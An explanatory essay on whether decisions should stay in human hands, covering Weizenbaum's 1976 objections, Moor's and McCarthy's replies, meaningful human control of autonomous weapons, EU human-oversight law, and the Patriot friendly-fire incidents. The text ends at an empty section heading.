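# Keeping Decisions in Human Hands: Weizenbaum's 1976 Objection, Meaningful Human Control of Weapons, and Legal Human-Oversight Duties

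## Three rules that keep a human in the decision

Computers help decide who gets a loan, which hospital patients need help first and which radar track an air-defence crew should fire at. Often the computer only advises and a person decides, whereas delegation gives the machine the power to settle the matter. The philosopher James Moor argued in 1979 that being able to make a decision is different from having the power to make it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. A pharmacist may know exactly what a doctor would prescribe and still have no authority to sign the prescription. Similarly, a computer may be able to decide a case well, but that doesn't oblige anyone to let it.

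Since the 1970s, people have proposed or enacted several rules that limit the delegation of decisions to machines. The main ones come from a computer scientist's moral argument, arms-control diplomacy and European legislation, and they differ in how much delegation they allow.

### What the rules require

Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008) was a German-born computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who became a critic of artificial intelligence from within the field. His program ELIZA, released in 1966, held typed conversations by matching patterns in the user's sentences and building replies from the user's own words, most famously in the manner of a psychiatrist. *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) explains that this role was convenient because a psychiatrist is one of the few people who can pose as knowing almost nothing about the world. If a patient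 mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist asks to hear about boats, the patient assumes the question has a purpose. According to *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024), some users nevertheless believed that ELIZA was intelligent, which greatly concerned Weizenbaum.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these may be correct. He still concluded that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". His rule forbids delegating such tasks, and he offered no safeguards under which a court could hand a verdict to a program.

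The weapons rule concerns autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The person who switches one on may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Campaigners and many governments ask for meaningful human control, which means that people must keep enough understanding, time and power over an attack for it to count as their decision. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), some states in the talks have pressed for binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control",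 a phrase that lets the required degree of control vary with the situation.

The weapons rule lets a machine choose what to hit, provided that people keep enough control over how, where and for how long it does so. The civil-society coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others. None of this is treaty law yet. In November 2026 the parties to the convention gave themselves two years to develop an instrument and left open whether it will be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The United States does not prohibit developing or using such weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

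Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. A decision is solely automated if no human has any meaningful involvement in it. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, is the core of a duty of human oversight. The makers of high-risk systems must design them, and the organisations that use them must staff them, so that people can understand, monitor, override and stop them. While the GDPR right protects a person against a particular decision, this duty covers the product and whoever runs it, even when the system treats everyone correctly. It allows a machine to do a great deal as long as someone competent supervises it.

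The United States has similar provisions. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites the scholar Ben Green's count of more than forty US government policies that require human oversight of, or involvement in, some algorithmic decision.

### In, on and out of the loop

The title of that article comes from engineering. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the phrase to a 1965 review for NASA, which divided control systems into those with and without "a human in the loop". Later writers added a position in between. The usual meaning now is that a person in the loop must approve each action, a person on the loop can only watch the machine and stop it, and a person out of the loop does neither.

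Crews can run the US Army's Patriot air-defence system with the operator either in the loop or on the loop. Patriot uses radar to detect and classify objects in the sky and launches missiles at the hostile ones. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked with the system on and off for more than 35 years, describes both settings. In semi-automatic mode the operator is in the loop, because the system will not fire without the operator's authorisation. In automatic mode the operator is on the loop, because the system fires if the operator does nothing to stop it.

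Patriot has no third switch position for "out of the loop". Taking humans out of the loop would mean leaving the battery in automatic mode and sending the crew away. In Hawley's experience, the crew's presence may change less than it seems, because an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report on killer robots by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch, similarly counts as "fully autonomous" both weapons with nobody on the loop and weapons whose human supervision is so limited that they are effectively out of the loop.

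Crews had reason to use Patriot's automatic mode, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast, and interceptions are too complex, for a person to take part directly in each step. But the logic behind the mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system that the United States built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is cluttered and misidentification is more likely. The Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

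During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot system shot down friendly aircraft in two of its eleven ballistic-missile engagements, first a British Tornado and then a US Navy F-18. The second case is hard to place on the loop diagram. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so they had units keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Then radar interference produced a false missile track, and the tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. The batteries below him were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the interceptor, finding no missile, homed in on the F-18.

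The man who gave the order either did not know or did not remember that it would launch a missile. On paper he was still a human in the loop, because nothing would have fired without his order. The Air Force responded by requiring its own specific authorisation for every Patriot shot. That put a person back in the loop, but ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, and in Hawley's view the change effectively removed Patriot from combat.

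DiNapoli argues that whether a person is "in" or "on" the loop depends on what the loop includes. His example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. The driver is in the loop if it covers all of driving, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to drop these terms and ask how much control people retain.

The terms remain useful as shorthand for who must act and when, though official usage is also inconsistent. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system much as above, and the Congressional Research Service equates that definition with "human out of the loop". But Human Rights Watch and IHRC (2013), a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, pointed out that the directive's term also covers weapons with a human supervisor. On that reading, an autonomous weapon can still have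 a human on the loop.

### Reasons behind the rules

A rule's ground is the reason someone offers for it, as distinct from what the rule requires. Two governments may sign the same text on different grounds, one wanting a human operator because machines misidentify aircraft and the other because a person should answer for each death. Crootof and colleagues list many roles that a human in the loop might play, including correcting errors, justifying decisions, protecting dignity, carrying accountability and adding friction to a process. They complain that regulators tend to put a person in the loop without deciding which of these roles the person should fill.

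Two questions help to sort the reasons for keeping a human in the decision. The first is whether the reason would still hold if the machine decided better than a person. If it would not, the reason is contingent. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a contingent reason for keeping today's AI out of fully autonomous weapons. In a statement that the Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes, he granted that such weapons may prove critical for national defence but held that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. If the systems became reliable enough, this objection would no longer apply, and anyone who still objected would need a different reason.

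A categorical reason for keeping a human in the decision would hold even if computers reached correct verdicts more often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes one to the computer scientist Henry Thompson, who argued that we should not let computer systems judge us unless they could recognise that they share in our humanity. Without that recognition, a computer judge would lack compassion and could not take responsibility for its decisions.

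"Better" has to mean better at the task itself, such as making loans that borrowers repay, or hitting hostile missiles and sparing friendly aircraft. Otherwise, a supporter of Thompson could reply that a judge without compassion never decides better, whatever its record, and the question would not sort any statements. Even with this definition, some statements are hard to sort. Weizenbaum wrote that we have no way of making computers wise "now", which sounds like a limit that could change, but he also wrote that they reach their decisions "always and necessarily" on unacceptable bases, which sounds permanent.

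The other question is what the human must do to fulfil the reason for having a person in charge. The philosopher Arthur Kuflik distinguished the ability to override a computer case by case from the ability to override it through periodic reviews, and a rule that requires only "oversight" could mean either. In the F-18 case, an Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not terminated the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unwarranted, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. If the reason for having a person in charge is that somebody should answer for the shot, the Army had such a person, but whether it was fair to blame him depended on what he had understood and what he could have done in the time available.

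### A refused loan

The reasons for keeping a human in the decision are easier to tell apart in a less violent case. Suppose a woman asks her bank for a loan to buy a van for her business. A scoring program rates her a poor risk based on her file and refuses the loan within seconds. She asks for a human to review the case. The bank might owe her that review for several reasons.

The applicant may think that the program made a mistake, perhaps by merging her record with that of someone with the same name or by reading a year of parental leave as a year without work. Whether this justifies human review depends on whether the program with a reviewer makes better decisions than the program alone. A program can predict repayment better than every loan officer on average and still make occasional mistakes that an officer would spot. But if reviewers reverse as many sound refusals as unsound ones,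 this reason for having them no longer holds. To correct the program's mistakes, a reviewer needs information that the program lacked or misread, time to consider it and authority to change the result. The reviewer does not need to meet the applicant.

She may instead want somebody to answer for the refusal. Better predictions do not obviously remove this reason for human involvement, because a customer wrongly refused by an excellent program still needs someone to complain to. The bank can compensate her without any person having handled her application, so this reason supports human involvement only if answering for the refusal means more than paying, for instance explaining the decision and accepting blame for it. The person who answers does not have to be the one who reads her file. It could be the manager who chose the program and set the score below which it refuses, provided the manager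 knows how the program behaves and can change or withdraw it. A clerk who confirms four hundred refusals a day is a much worse candidate, for roughly the reasons Hawley gave in defence of the tactical director.

Or she may feel that the bank owes her a hearing from someone who can grasp what the refusal means to her. Her complaint stands even if the program was right and she would have defaulted, so this ground is categorical. Meeting it takes a person who listens, considers what she says and gives reasons she can reply to. It is less clear whether a hearing counts if the officer has no power to change the outcome. The back-office reviewer who was enough to catch errors does not meet this need, because she never learns that he exists. A patient officer without access to the data may treat her respectfully but leave the namesake's debts on her file.

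## Weizenbaum's case that some decisions should not be given to computers

Weizenbaum spent the first seven chapters of *Computer Power and Human Reason* mainly preparing his argument, explaining what tools do to the people who use them, how computers work and why everyday language is hard to program. In the last three, he argued at length that some decisions should stay with people. According to Schweitzer Online, those chapters cover artificial intelligence, incomprehensible programs and the "imperialism of instrumental reason". Instrumental reason means finding the best way to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth having.

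In the introduction to his 1976 book, Weizenbaum wrote that however intelligent machines become, some acts "ought to be attempted only by humans" (quoted in the blog post *the consequences of materialist*, 2021). His claim was about what computers ought to do, but the AI researcher John McCarthy, in a review of the book, took it to be that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) pointed him to page 210, where he had written that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. On page 198 he had also called it wrong to argue from present ignorance alone that computers can never do something. He therefore needed reasons that would apply even to a very capable machine, and he gave several, often without clearly separating them.

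### Deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum wrote that instrumental reason can make decisions, "but there is all the difference between deciding and choosing" (p. 259, quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, Berry, 2023). A program decides when it applies its rules to its data and produces a result. He refused to call such a result a judgment, because a process of pure logic "could have only one outcome" (p. 44). Choosing also depends on what the person cares about. In Just Tech's summary, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, choice comes from judgment, which can include emotions and other non-mathematical factors. Weizenbaum did not always keep to these terms, since he allowed that computers can make "psychiatric judgments" (p. 227).

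Weizenbaum took the contrast between deciding and choosing partly from the philosopher Hannah Arendt. In an essay on the Pentagon Papers, the leaked official history of American policy in Vietnam, she wrote of war planners who "did not judge; they calculated". Their memos, she wrote, sometimes gave the impression that a computer had been let loose in Southeast Asia. The planners were human, but by Weizenbaum's standard they had still failed to choose. His standard therefore requires more than a person's signature, since a bank clerk who confirms a refusal by comparing a score with a cut-off has decided without choosing.

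Weizenbaum thought that calculation fails where human interests and values conflict and have no common measure. Suppose two parents each want custody of a child, and one offers the steadier home while the other has the closer bond. A program can produce an answer if someone assigns numbers to steadiness and closeness, but that person has then made the choice for every family the program is used for.

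In *Wisdom and Machines*, a largely admiring review, Angus (1979) objected that Weizenbaum had concentrated on calculation and its defects and left readers wondering what judgment is. The complaint is fair, because if judgment only means taking more things into account, a larger program might manage it. Weizenbaum's best answer is his view of where human knowledge comes from.

### An alien intelligence

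On page 210 Weizenbaum asked how a machine's "socialization", the knowledge it picks up from its experience of the world, must differ from a human being's. He called the answer obvious but gave it in the same chapter, although the preface of *Human-like Computers* says he did not bother to. His answer was that people know some things because they have human bodies, and others because people have treated them as human beings since infancy. A child learns what comfort is when a parent picks her up, and a computer could not get that knowledge from any number of true sentences about comfort.

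A computer has neither a human body nor a human childhood, so it must acquire its knowledge in another way. When Weizenbaum restated page 213 for McCarthy, he wrote that its intelligence will therefore always be alien to human intelligence in "a certain range of human affairs". The range is limited, and the argument does not rule out using a computer to work out the structure of a molecule. But a trial or a course of psychiatric treatment depends on what somebody meant, feared or intended. A computer judging a defendant or a patient would lack the understanding the case requires, even if it got the answer right.

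Weizenbaum illustrated the point with an American judge who, however intelligent and fair-minded, could not sit in a Japanese family court because he would be a stranger to the problems that arise in that culture. The example helps him less than he thought, because this kind of strangeness between people comes in degrees and can shrink. An American can learn Japanese, marry in Osaka and after thirty years know a good deal about Japanese families. A machine could in principle spend thirty years among people too. To hold that its strangeness would never shrink enough, Weizenbaum has to rely heavily on its lack of a human body. He also has to explain how much strangeness is too much, since courts already let wealthy judges sentence poor defendants whose lives they have never shared.

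On page 227 Weizenbaum compared a computer that acts as a judge or a psychiatrist to a very sophisticated coin-flipper. Even its correct results, he wrote, would rest on bases that "no human being should be willing to accept". A judge who convicts by tossing a coin wrongs even a guilty defendant, because the verdict did not depend on what the defendant did.

Weizenbaum compared computer decisions to coin flips, but a coin is wrong half the time, and a program that was right in ninety-nine trials out of a hundred would not be much like one. The comparison persuades only someone who already thinks that the basis of a verdict matters apart from its accuracy. Moor, in his reply to Weizenbaum, thought a good enough record could settle the matter. Opponents of autonomous weapons have since argued, much as Weizenbaum did, that a machine could kill the right person without having the right reasons.

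If Weizenbaum was right that the basis of a decision matters, a human reviewer must do more than check the program's verdict. A judge who finds the verdict correct and signs it has not changed its basis. To meet his objection, she must consider the evidence and the defendant and reach a verdict herself, so the program saves her very little time.

### The psychiatrist

Weizenbaum had a personal reason to write about psychiatry. Angus recounts that people hailed ELIZA, his program that imitated a therapist, as the start of efficient electronic psychotherapy for far more patients than available professionals could treat. McCarthy saw nothing wrong with this if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the brain, also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm it does to the patient and the surgeon.

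Weizenbaum feared that a patient in the care of a machine would come to see himself as an object. He compared this with surgery, where a surgeon has to distance herself from the patient while she is cutting. He thought many surgeons end up seeing everyone that way, including themselves. On page 266 he wrote that we dehumanise an individual whenever we treat him as "less than a whole person". In Chapter 10 he gave the general rule that nobody should substitute a computer for a human function that involves respect, understanding and love between people.

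Weizenbaum put such projects in the same class as a proposal to couple an animal's visual system and brain to computers. Stephen Downes, summarising an article by Weizenbaum that shares wording with the book, quotes his test for that class: the very thought of the thing "ought to give rise to feelings of disgust in every civilized person". Downes found the argument weaker here than in Weizenbaum's general plea for moral limits on science. It is hard to disagree, since the test gives people who feel no disgust at a computer therapist no reason to object to one. Weizenbaum partly conceded this in a passage that appears among Goodreads' *Computer Power and Human Reason Quotes*, where he wrote that his judgments about what ought not to be done had no moral force except on himself, and urged others to consider what their work was doing to them.

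Weizenbaum's argument about patients' self-image does not depend on disgust. It is categorical, because it would still hold if the machine relieved depression better than any therapist. But it depends on a prediction that patients will come to feel more like objects. Researchers could test this by following people through a year of machine therapy and asking how they see themselves. If the patients felt no more like objects than before, the argument would fail, however well or badly the therapy had worked.

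Weizenbaum also said he could not see how such a system could "cure" anyone in a reasonable sense of the word. This is a different kind of claim because it makes being understood part of the cure, so no machine could ever do better. A psychiatrist who counts cures by the patient's symptoms uses the word differently.

Weizenbaum's objection therefore requires different things of a judge and a psychiatrist. A judge could perhaps satisfy him without being in the same room as the defendant, provided she understood the case and reached the verdict herself. A psychiatrist who read transcripts and approved a machine's replies without meeting the patient would not satisfy him, even if every reply was good.

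### Vietnam and "what the machine says"

The other main part of the argument concerns the people who use the machine, and it is older than the book. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in a 1960 article in *Science* that although people may in principle be able to work out how any machine behaves, this could take longer than the machine needs to finish its task. In that case, their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He advised people to be sure, before starting a machine that is too fast to interrupt, that the purpose they put into it is the one they want. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) he added that some people like to hand decisions to a device because it seems objective and relieves them of responsibility if things go badly.

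Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, quoted Wiener's 1960 warning and thought it had come true. He thought some powerful programs could be understood. Mathlab, a program that did applied mathematics, rested on explicit theories, so a user who doubted a result was either disagreeing with the mathematics or had found a bug. But he thought many programs the government and military relied on were patchworks of programming techniques. Teams wrote them over many years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time anyone used them. His examples were the target-selection systems used in Vietnam and the war games used in the Pentagon.

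Weizenbaum expected that officials would make decisions by rules nobody knew explicitly, and that nobody would dare to change those rules because any substantial change was likely to break the system. His father used to end arguments by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could at least read what was written, imagine the author and disagree. He argued that the Pentagon's systems had, in a real sense, no authors, and that "no human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says'".

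Taken literally, that last sentence is too strong. Weizenbaum more plausibly meant that people remain responsible but feel less so when a machine is involved. In the same passage he wrote that a bomber pilot is not responsible for burned children because he never sees them, and he can hardly have meant that distance excuses the pilot. A few pages later he insisted that the computer scientist, like everyone else, is responsible for his actions, though this is hard to accept when authority appears to rest with "distant and anonymous forces". He had fled Nazi Germany at thirteen, and according to *Judging Computation* he said that the conduct of German academics under Hitler weighed on him when he saw how MIT behaved.

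The difference affects the remedy. If officials are hiding behind a computer, others can expose them and hold them to account. If nobody can fairly be blamed, somebody has to prevent the harm earlier by refusing to install the system.

Weizenbaum did not name the systems he had in mind, but there is independent evidence about one of the computers used in the Vietnam War. In *More Bombs, More Shells, More Napalm*, the economists Dell and Querubin (2016) studied an algorithm that combined the answers to 169 questions about each South Vietnamese hamlet into a security score from 1 (very insecure) to 5 (very secure), then rounded it to a whole number. The mainframe did not save or print the unrounded scores, so Air Force planners saw only the rounded ones. Hamlets that scored just below a rounding threshold were substantially more likely to be bombed than hamlets that scored just above it.

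This supports much of what Weizenbaum said. Planners still chose the targets, since a low rating made bombing more likely without ordering it. But a rounding rule could lead them to bomb one hamlet and spare a nearly identical one, and they could not see from their printouts which hamlets were borderline cases. The example fits his complaint about missing authors less well, because the rating had an explicit method that economists could still describe more than forty years later. The planners may have needed only one more column of figures to identify the borderline cases.

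In chapter 9 Weizenbaum returned to the Vietnam War with two different stories about computers. He wrote that officers had no idea what went on inside their computers, which in effect chose which hamlets to bomb. He also wrote that during the secret bombing of Cambodia the Pentagon had its computers turn true strike reports into false ones, which senior officials then read and believed. The computers made no decision in the Cambodian case. People decided to lie and programmed a machine to do it, and the lie was more convincing because it came from a computer. A rule against delegating decisions would not have helped. The deceived officials needed access to the original reports and some reason to doubt a printout.

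Weizenbaum thought that other technologies, not just computers, let people avoid moral questions. A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, outlines his story of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They felt that moral opposition was not enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines as a technical alternative. In the 1972 article he had described the same habit in general terms, writing that a simple man asks whether something is good, while technology "asks 'will it work?'"

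### Side effects that nobody can undo

In Chapter 10, Weizenbaum also advised, as a precaution, against computer applications that would have irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects, unless they met a pressing human need that could not readily be met another way. His example, which Downes mentions, was automatic speech recognition. In his reply to McCarthy, Weizenbaum said that the project's chief sponsor saw it as a long step towards "a fully automated battlefield", and that he expected governments and other large organisations to use it for snooping.

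Weizenbaum did foresee those effects. His 1972 article gives a clearer idea of the irreversible kind he had in mind, using the example of the microscope. Its inventors could not have known that it would help overturn the belief that disease is a punishment from God, and so weaken the Church's authority. He feared a comparable change from large computer systems that hold a society's knowledge. People come to depend on these systems and cannot abandon them, so each generation passes on a larger system to the next, whereas people sift what they know every time they teach it. On page 236 of his 1976 book, he wrote that systems "initially intended to 'help' people" with decisions had already become indispensable to users who did not understand them.

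Some computer errors cause harm that cannot be undone. On 11 September 1971 a programming error destroyed 117 high-altitude weather balloons at once, and Weizenbaum pointed out that a similar error in a military command system could launch nuclear missiles. Engineers can answer that argument by building more reliable systems. Evidence could also remove his worry about dependence, but evidence that a system decides well would not, because the better it decides, the sooner people will forget how to do without it. To guard against this, somebody has to be able to switch the system off and carry on working. That requires people to keep practising the task themselves, which a reviewer who approves each of the machine's decisions does not do.

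### If someone built a wise machine

Weizenbaum wrote that the "most elementary insight" is that we should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom while we cannot make them wise (p. 227). He also held that every possible computer would reach its decisions on an unacceptable basis, and if so, the rule needs no time limit. Perhaps he regarded the insight as the least that an enthusiast for artificial intelligence would have to accept, since someone who expects wise computers one day can still agree that computers should not be judges until then.

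If the enthusiast were right and someone built a wise machine, the elementary insight would no longer apply. To keep his objection about alien bases, Weizenbaum would have to argue either that the machine is not wise or that its wisdom is not the kind a trial needs. His fear for the patient might still hold if the machine understood people but did not care about them, though patients who came to regard it as somebody would have less reason to feel like objects. The precautionary reason would get stronger, because few people would want to switch off a wise machine. The worry about responsibility would also get stronger, at least at first, because a minister who followed the machine's advice would have a better excuse if that advice was usually good.

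Weizenbaum's reasons also apply to different decisions, even without imagining a wise machine. Another lecture slide, University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do*, lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning as decisions that Weizenbaum would keep from computers, especially because large AI programs are incomprehensible. That reason fits battlefield planning but doesn't explain psychotherapy, because ELIZA was a small program whose workings he had described in print, and he still would not have let it treat anyone. Nor would it rule out a one-page table that set prison sentences by the offence and the number of previous convictions. Everyone could read the table and know who wrote it, but a judge who applied it without looking at the defendant would still be calculating rather than judging. Conversely, a program that nobody understood might schedule hospital lifts for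 years without harming anyone's dignity, and the question of who was responsible for it would arise only when a patient got stuck.

Weizenbaum did not explain how anyone would establish that a machine was wise. A long record of good decisions would not have convinced him, because he had already granted that an alien intelligence might make some. Asking the machine for its reasons would help only if people could distinguish the reasons it had acted on from sentences it had learned to produce, and ELIZA's users had not been good at this.

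## Moor and other critics: judge the computer by its competence

If people can't tell whether a computer is wise or just lucky, Weizenbaum's rule is the cautious choice. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, thought they could tell, much as they judge a new doctor by how her decisions turn out and the reasons she gives. He ruled out only one kind of decision for computers. Whether they should make any other decision depended on how well they did it and on the consequences of letting them.

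### What counts as deciding

Moor first addressed the objection that computers do not decide anything. He distinguished two senses of deciding. In the narrow sense, it means arriving at a selection, as when someone picks a card for a magician. In the broad sense, it also includes the work beforehand, such as finding and comparing the options. A coin can decide only in the narrow sense, and the objectors thought the same was true of a computer.

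Moor's counterexample was a checkers program by the computer scientist A. L. Samuel. By Samuel's estimate, exploring every line of play would have taken a thousand billion billion centuries, so the program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach, using a formula in which each term stood for some arrangement of pieces and squares. As it played more games, sometimes against itself, it changed the weights of the terms and tried new terms, and in time it beat a human champion. A person could play by the same formula, though far more slowly, and everyone would say she was deciding on her moves. Moor concluded that the program decides in the broad sense too.

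Moor didn't think deciding had to be conscious, since drivers make complicated decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else. To those who said people merely use computers to make decisions, he replied that Americans also use their president to make decisions, and the president still decides.

Weizenbaum could have accepted all of this, since his complaint was that computers decide without choosing. Samuel's program compares positions without caring who wins. Moor wanted evidence that such a lack makes the decisions worse.

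### The record and the reasons

Moor thought that, for most intellectual tasks, nobody yet knew whether computers would ever match people. The AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had written in 1958 that machines would handle the whole range of human problems in the "visible future", while the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought further significant progress extremely unlikely. Moor thought both predictions went beyond the evidence. He pointed to DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. It rivalled the best human experts on certain families of molecules but performed at a novice's level or worse in most other chemistry.

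How to judge a computer's competence depends on the task. Some tasks have clear standards, so every decision is plainly right or wrong. A horse-racing tipster can show competence by repeatedly picking winners, without explaining his method. Other tasks have fuzzy standards. It may be impossible to count how many correct grades a professor has given, but a colleague can ask why she gave a particular essay a B and judge her reasons. The fuzzier the standards, the more weight Moor gave to the decision-maker's justifications and the less to the record.

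Moor's example of a computer working under fuzzy standards was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on drugs for hospital patients with bacterial infections. Doctors often have to start treatment before the laboratory has identified the bacteria, and many are not specialists. MYCIN asked for the test results, then about factors such as allergies and kidney function. It recommended a therapy by applying more than 200 rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". A doctor could ask why it wanted a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

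The 75% figure measures agreement with experts, who by Moor's own account disagreed with one another about some therapies. He didn't report how often they would have accepted each other's advice, so 75% could be poor or about as good as doctors get.

MYCIN's explanations are better evidence because they came from the same rules that produced the advice, so a doctor could read the reasons on which the program had acted. Moor did not require this of every computer. He thought examining a program's workings was useful in practice but not essential in principle, since we judge other people competent without looking inside them. A program could therefore pass his test with excellent justifications that had nothing to do with how it reached its verdicts. This wouldn't matter to someone betting on horses, but it would matter a great deal in a criminal court, where no clear record exists and the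 justifications are most of the evidence.

### The informed outsider

Weizenbaum called it a "monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer. Moor thought Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. There may be good reasons to deny an outsider the power to decide, but an outsider who has learnt the relevant facts can decide well. A physician from abroad may make better medical decisions than anybody in the tribe she is visiting, and a computer may be very good at treating bacterial infections even though it never has one.

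Both examples are easy cases because they are medical. Bacteria don't depend on local custom, so the physician can bring most of her knowledge with her. Weizenbaum was writing about trials and psychiatry, where he thought some of the necessary knowledge comes only from living a human life. If he is right, giving the computer more information won't help. Weizenbaum had little evidence for this claim beyond his account of how children learn, and Moor had no evidence against it.

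John McCarthy did offer some evidence in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), where he pointed to people who are deaf and blind and still develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. Their example shows that a mind can reach ordinary human understanding with much less sensory input than most people have. It is weaker evidence about computers, because deaf-blind people have human bodies and were raised by other people, and Weizenbaum thought a computer would lack both the body and the upbringing.

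The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had worked on DENDRAL, found this part of the book convincing. In a review he sent to the *New York Times*, Lederberg (1976) dismissed most of what Weizenbaum wrote about the limits of machines as repeated assertions of personal faith. But he agreed that compassion and judgement need the lifelong experience of having been human, "of having shared love". He thought it unlikely and undesirable that machines would get that experience, so many matters would remain for humans alone. He added that the people we trust for ethical guidance should have to qualify on the same grounds, a test that would rule out a judge without compassion as well as a computer.

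Moor also found the word "bases" ambiguous in Weizenbaum's claim that computers always and necessarily decide on bases nobody should accept. It could mean the computer's internal workings or the justifications it could give. The workings are weak grounds for the objection, because whether they resemble human ones depends on how they are described. Samuel's program looks ahead as a human player does, but it also uses a formula, which a human player does not. A computer that surpassed people would very probably work differently from them anyway. Moor could also conceive of a computer that justified its verdicts with detailed precedents or even a superb theory of justice. Perhaps no computer ever will, but we would have to learn that from experience, so it would not show that computers necessarily decide on unacceptable bases.

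Moor's is a good reply to the comparison with coin-flipping, because a coin toss gives no reasons for its result. A program that convicts a man because of what he did, and can show this, has not decided at random, whatever else is wrong with letting it judge. But the reply works only if the reasons the program gives are the ones that produced the verdict, a condition Moor left out.

### Cures and side effects

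Responding to Weizenbaum's remark about lobotomy, McCarthy preferred to say that the operation doesn't cure anyone, because it destroys essential parts of the patient's personality. If "cure" is used this way, the damage to self-image that Weizenbaum feared would count against computer psychotherapy like any other side effect. One question McCarthy proposed for a public debate was whether it is immoral to try to write a program that gives psychiatric treatment, provided its benefits and side effects are tested with the precautions customary in medicine.

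McCarthy thought work on a program to treat patients was premature until scientists understood mental processes better, and he knew of no candidate he would support. In 1976 neither he nor Weizenbaum would have let a computer treat patients, but successful trials would have removed McCarthy's objection and not Weizenbaum's.

Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked on MYCIN and DENDRAL, attacked the more general claim about dehumanisation. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced the book to an argument with two premises. The first is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever people cannot describe in a language. The conclusion is that it is wrong to have computers deal with human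 affairs. Buchanan doubted that the first premise was as simple as it looked, because an election treats voters as anonymous units and nobody would want it to do otherwise. So even if computers never fully understand people, someone still has to show that using one for a particular task dehumanises them. He added that, taken to extremes, the argument would rank the worst human decision-maker above the best program anyone could ever write.

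Both reviewers also doubted Weizenbaum's advice to avoid applications with irreversible and unforeseeable side effects. Buchanan thought it would rule out research on energy, transport and almost anything else interesting enough to be of use in the next century, but he left out Weizenbaum's exception for pressing human needs. Lederberg accepted that automatic speech recognition might make large-scale wiretapping irresistible, but thought it might also free millions of office workers from typing up other people's words. He did not share Weizenbaum's confidence about which inventions are dangerous.

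### Three maxims and a car

Moor considered three rules that might still bar computers from making some important decisions even if they became competent at a wide range of them. He called all three rules dubious and gave a counterexample to each.

The first was that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make. Moor saw its appeal, since even a competent computer would only make someone's life worse by deciding which shoe they put on first in the morning. But people may also want to make medical decisions that a computer would make far better. Moor thought there was a powerful moral argument for letting the computer decide if that would save many lives.

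The second rule is that computers should never make decisions that humans make more competently. Moor answered that some factory work and long space flights are so boring or dangerous that we should accept slightly worse decisions from computers to spare people from them.

The third rule, which Moor found the most reasonable, is that computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override. But he imagined a case in which far fewer people die on the roads when computers drive than when people do, and the accident rate soars whenever a person overrides the computer. He argued that there would then be a persuasive case for giving the driver no way to override it.

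He made up the facts in this example, and only measurement can show whether overriding a particular machine does more harm than good. But a counterexample to "never" only has to be possible, and this one succeeds against anyone who wants an override because it makes people safer. The example also relies on a clear standard, since everybody can agree on what a crash is. If a program recommended prison sentences and a judge could depart from them, a researcher would need to know which sentences were right to find out whether her departures made things worse, and the right sentence is exactly what is in dispute when she departs. We can therefore learn little from the car example about the courtroom decisions that Weizenbaum cared about most.

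### Who sets the weights

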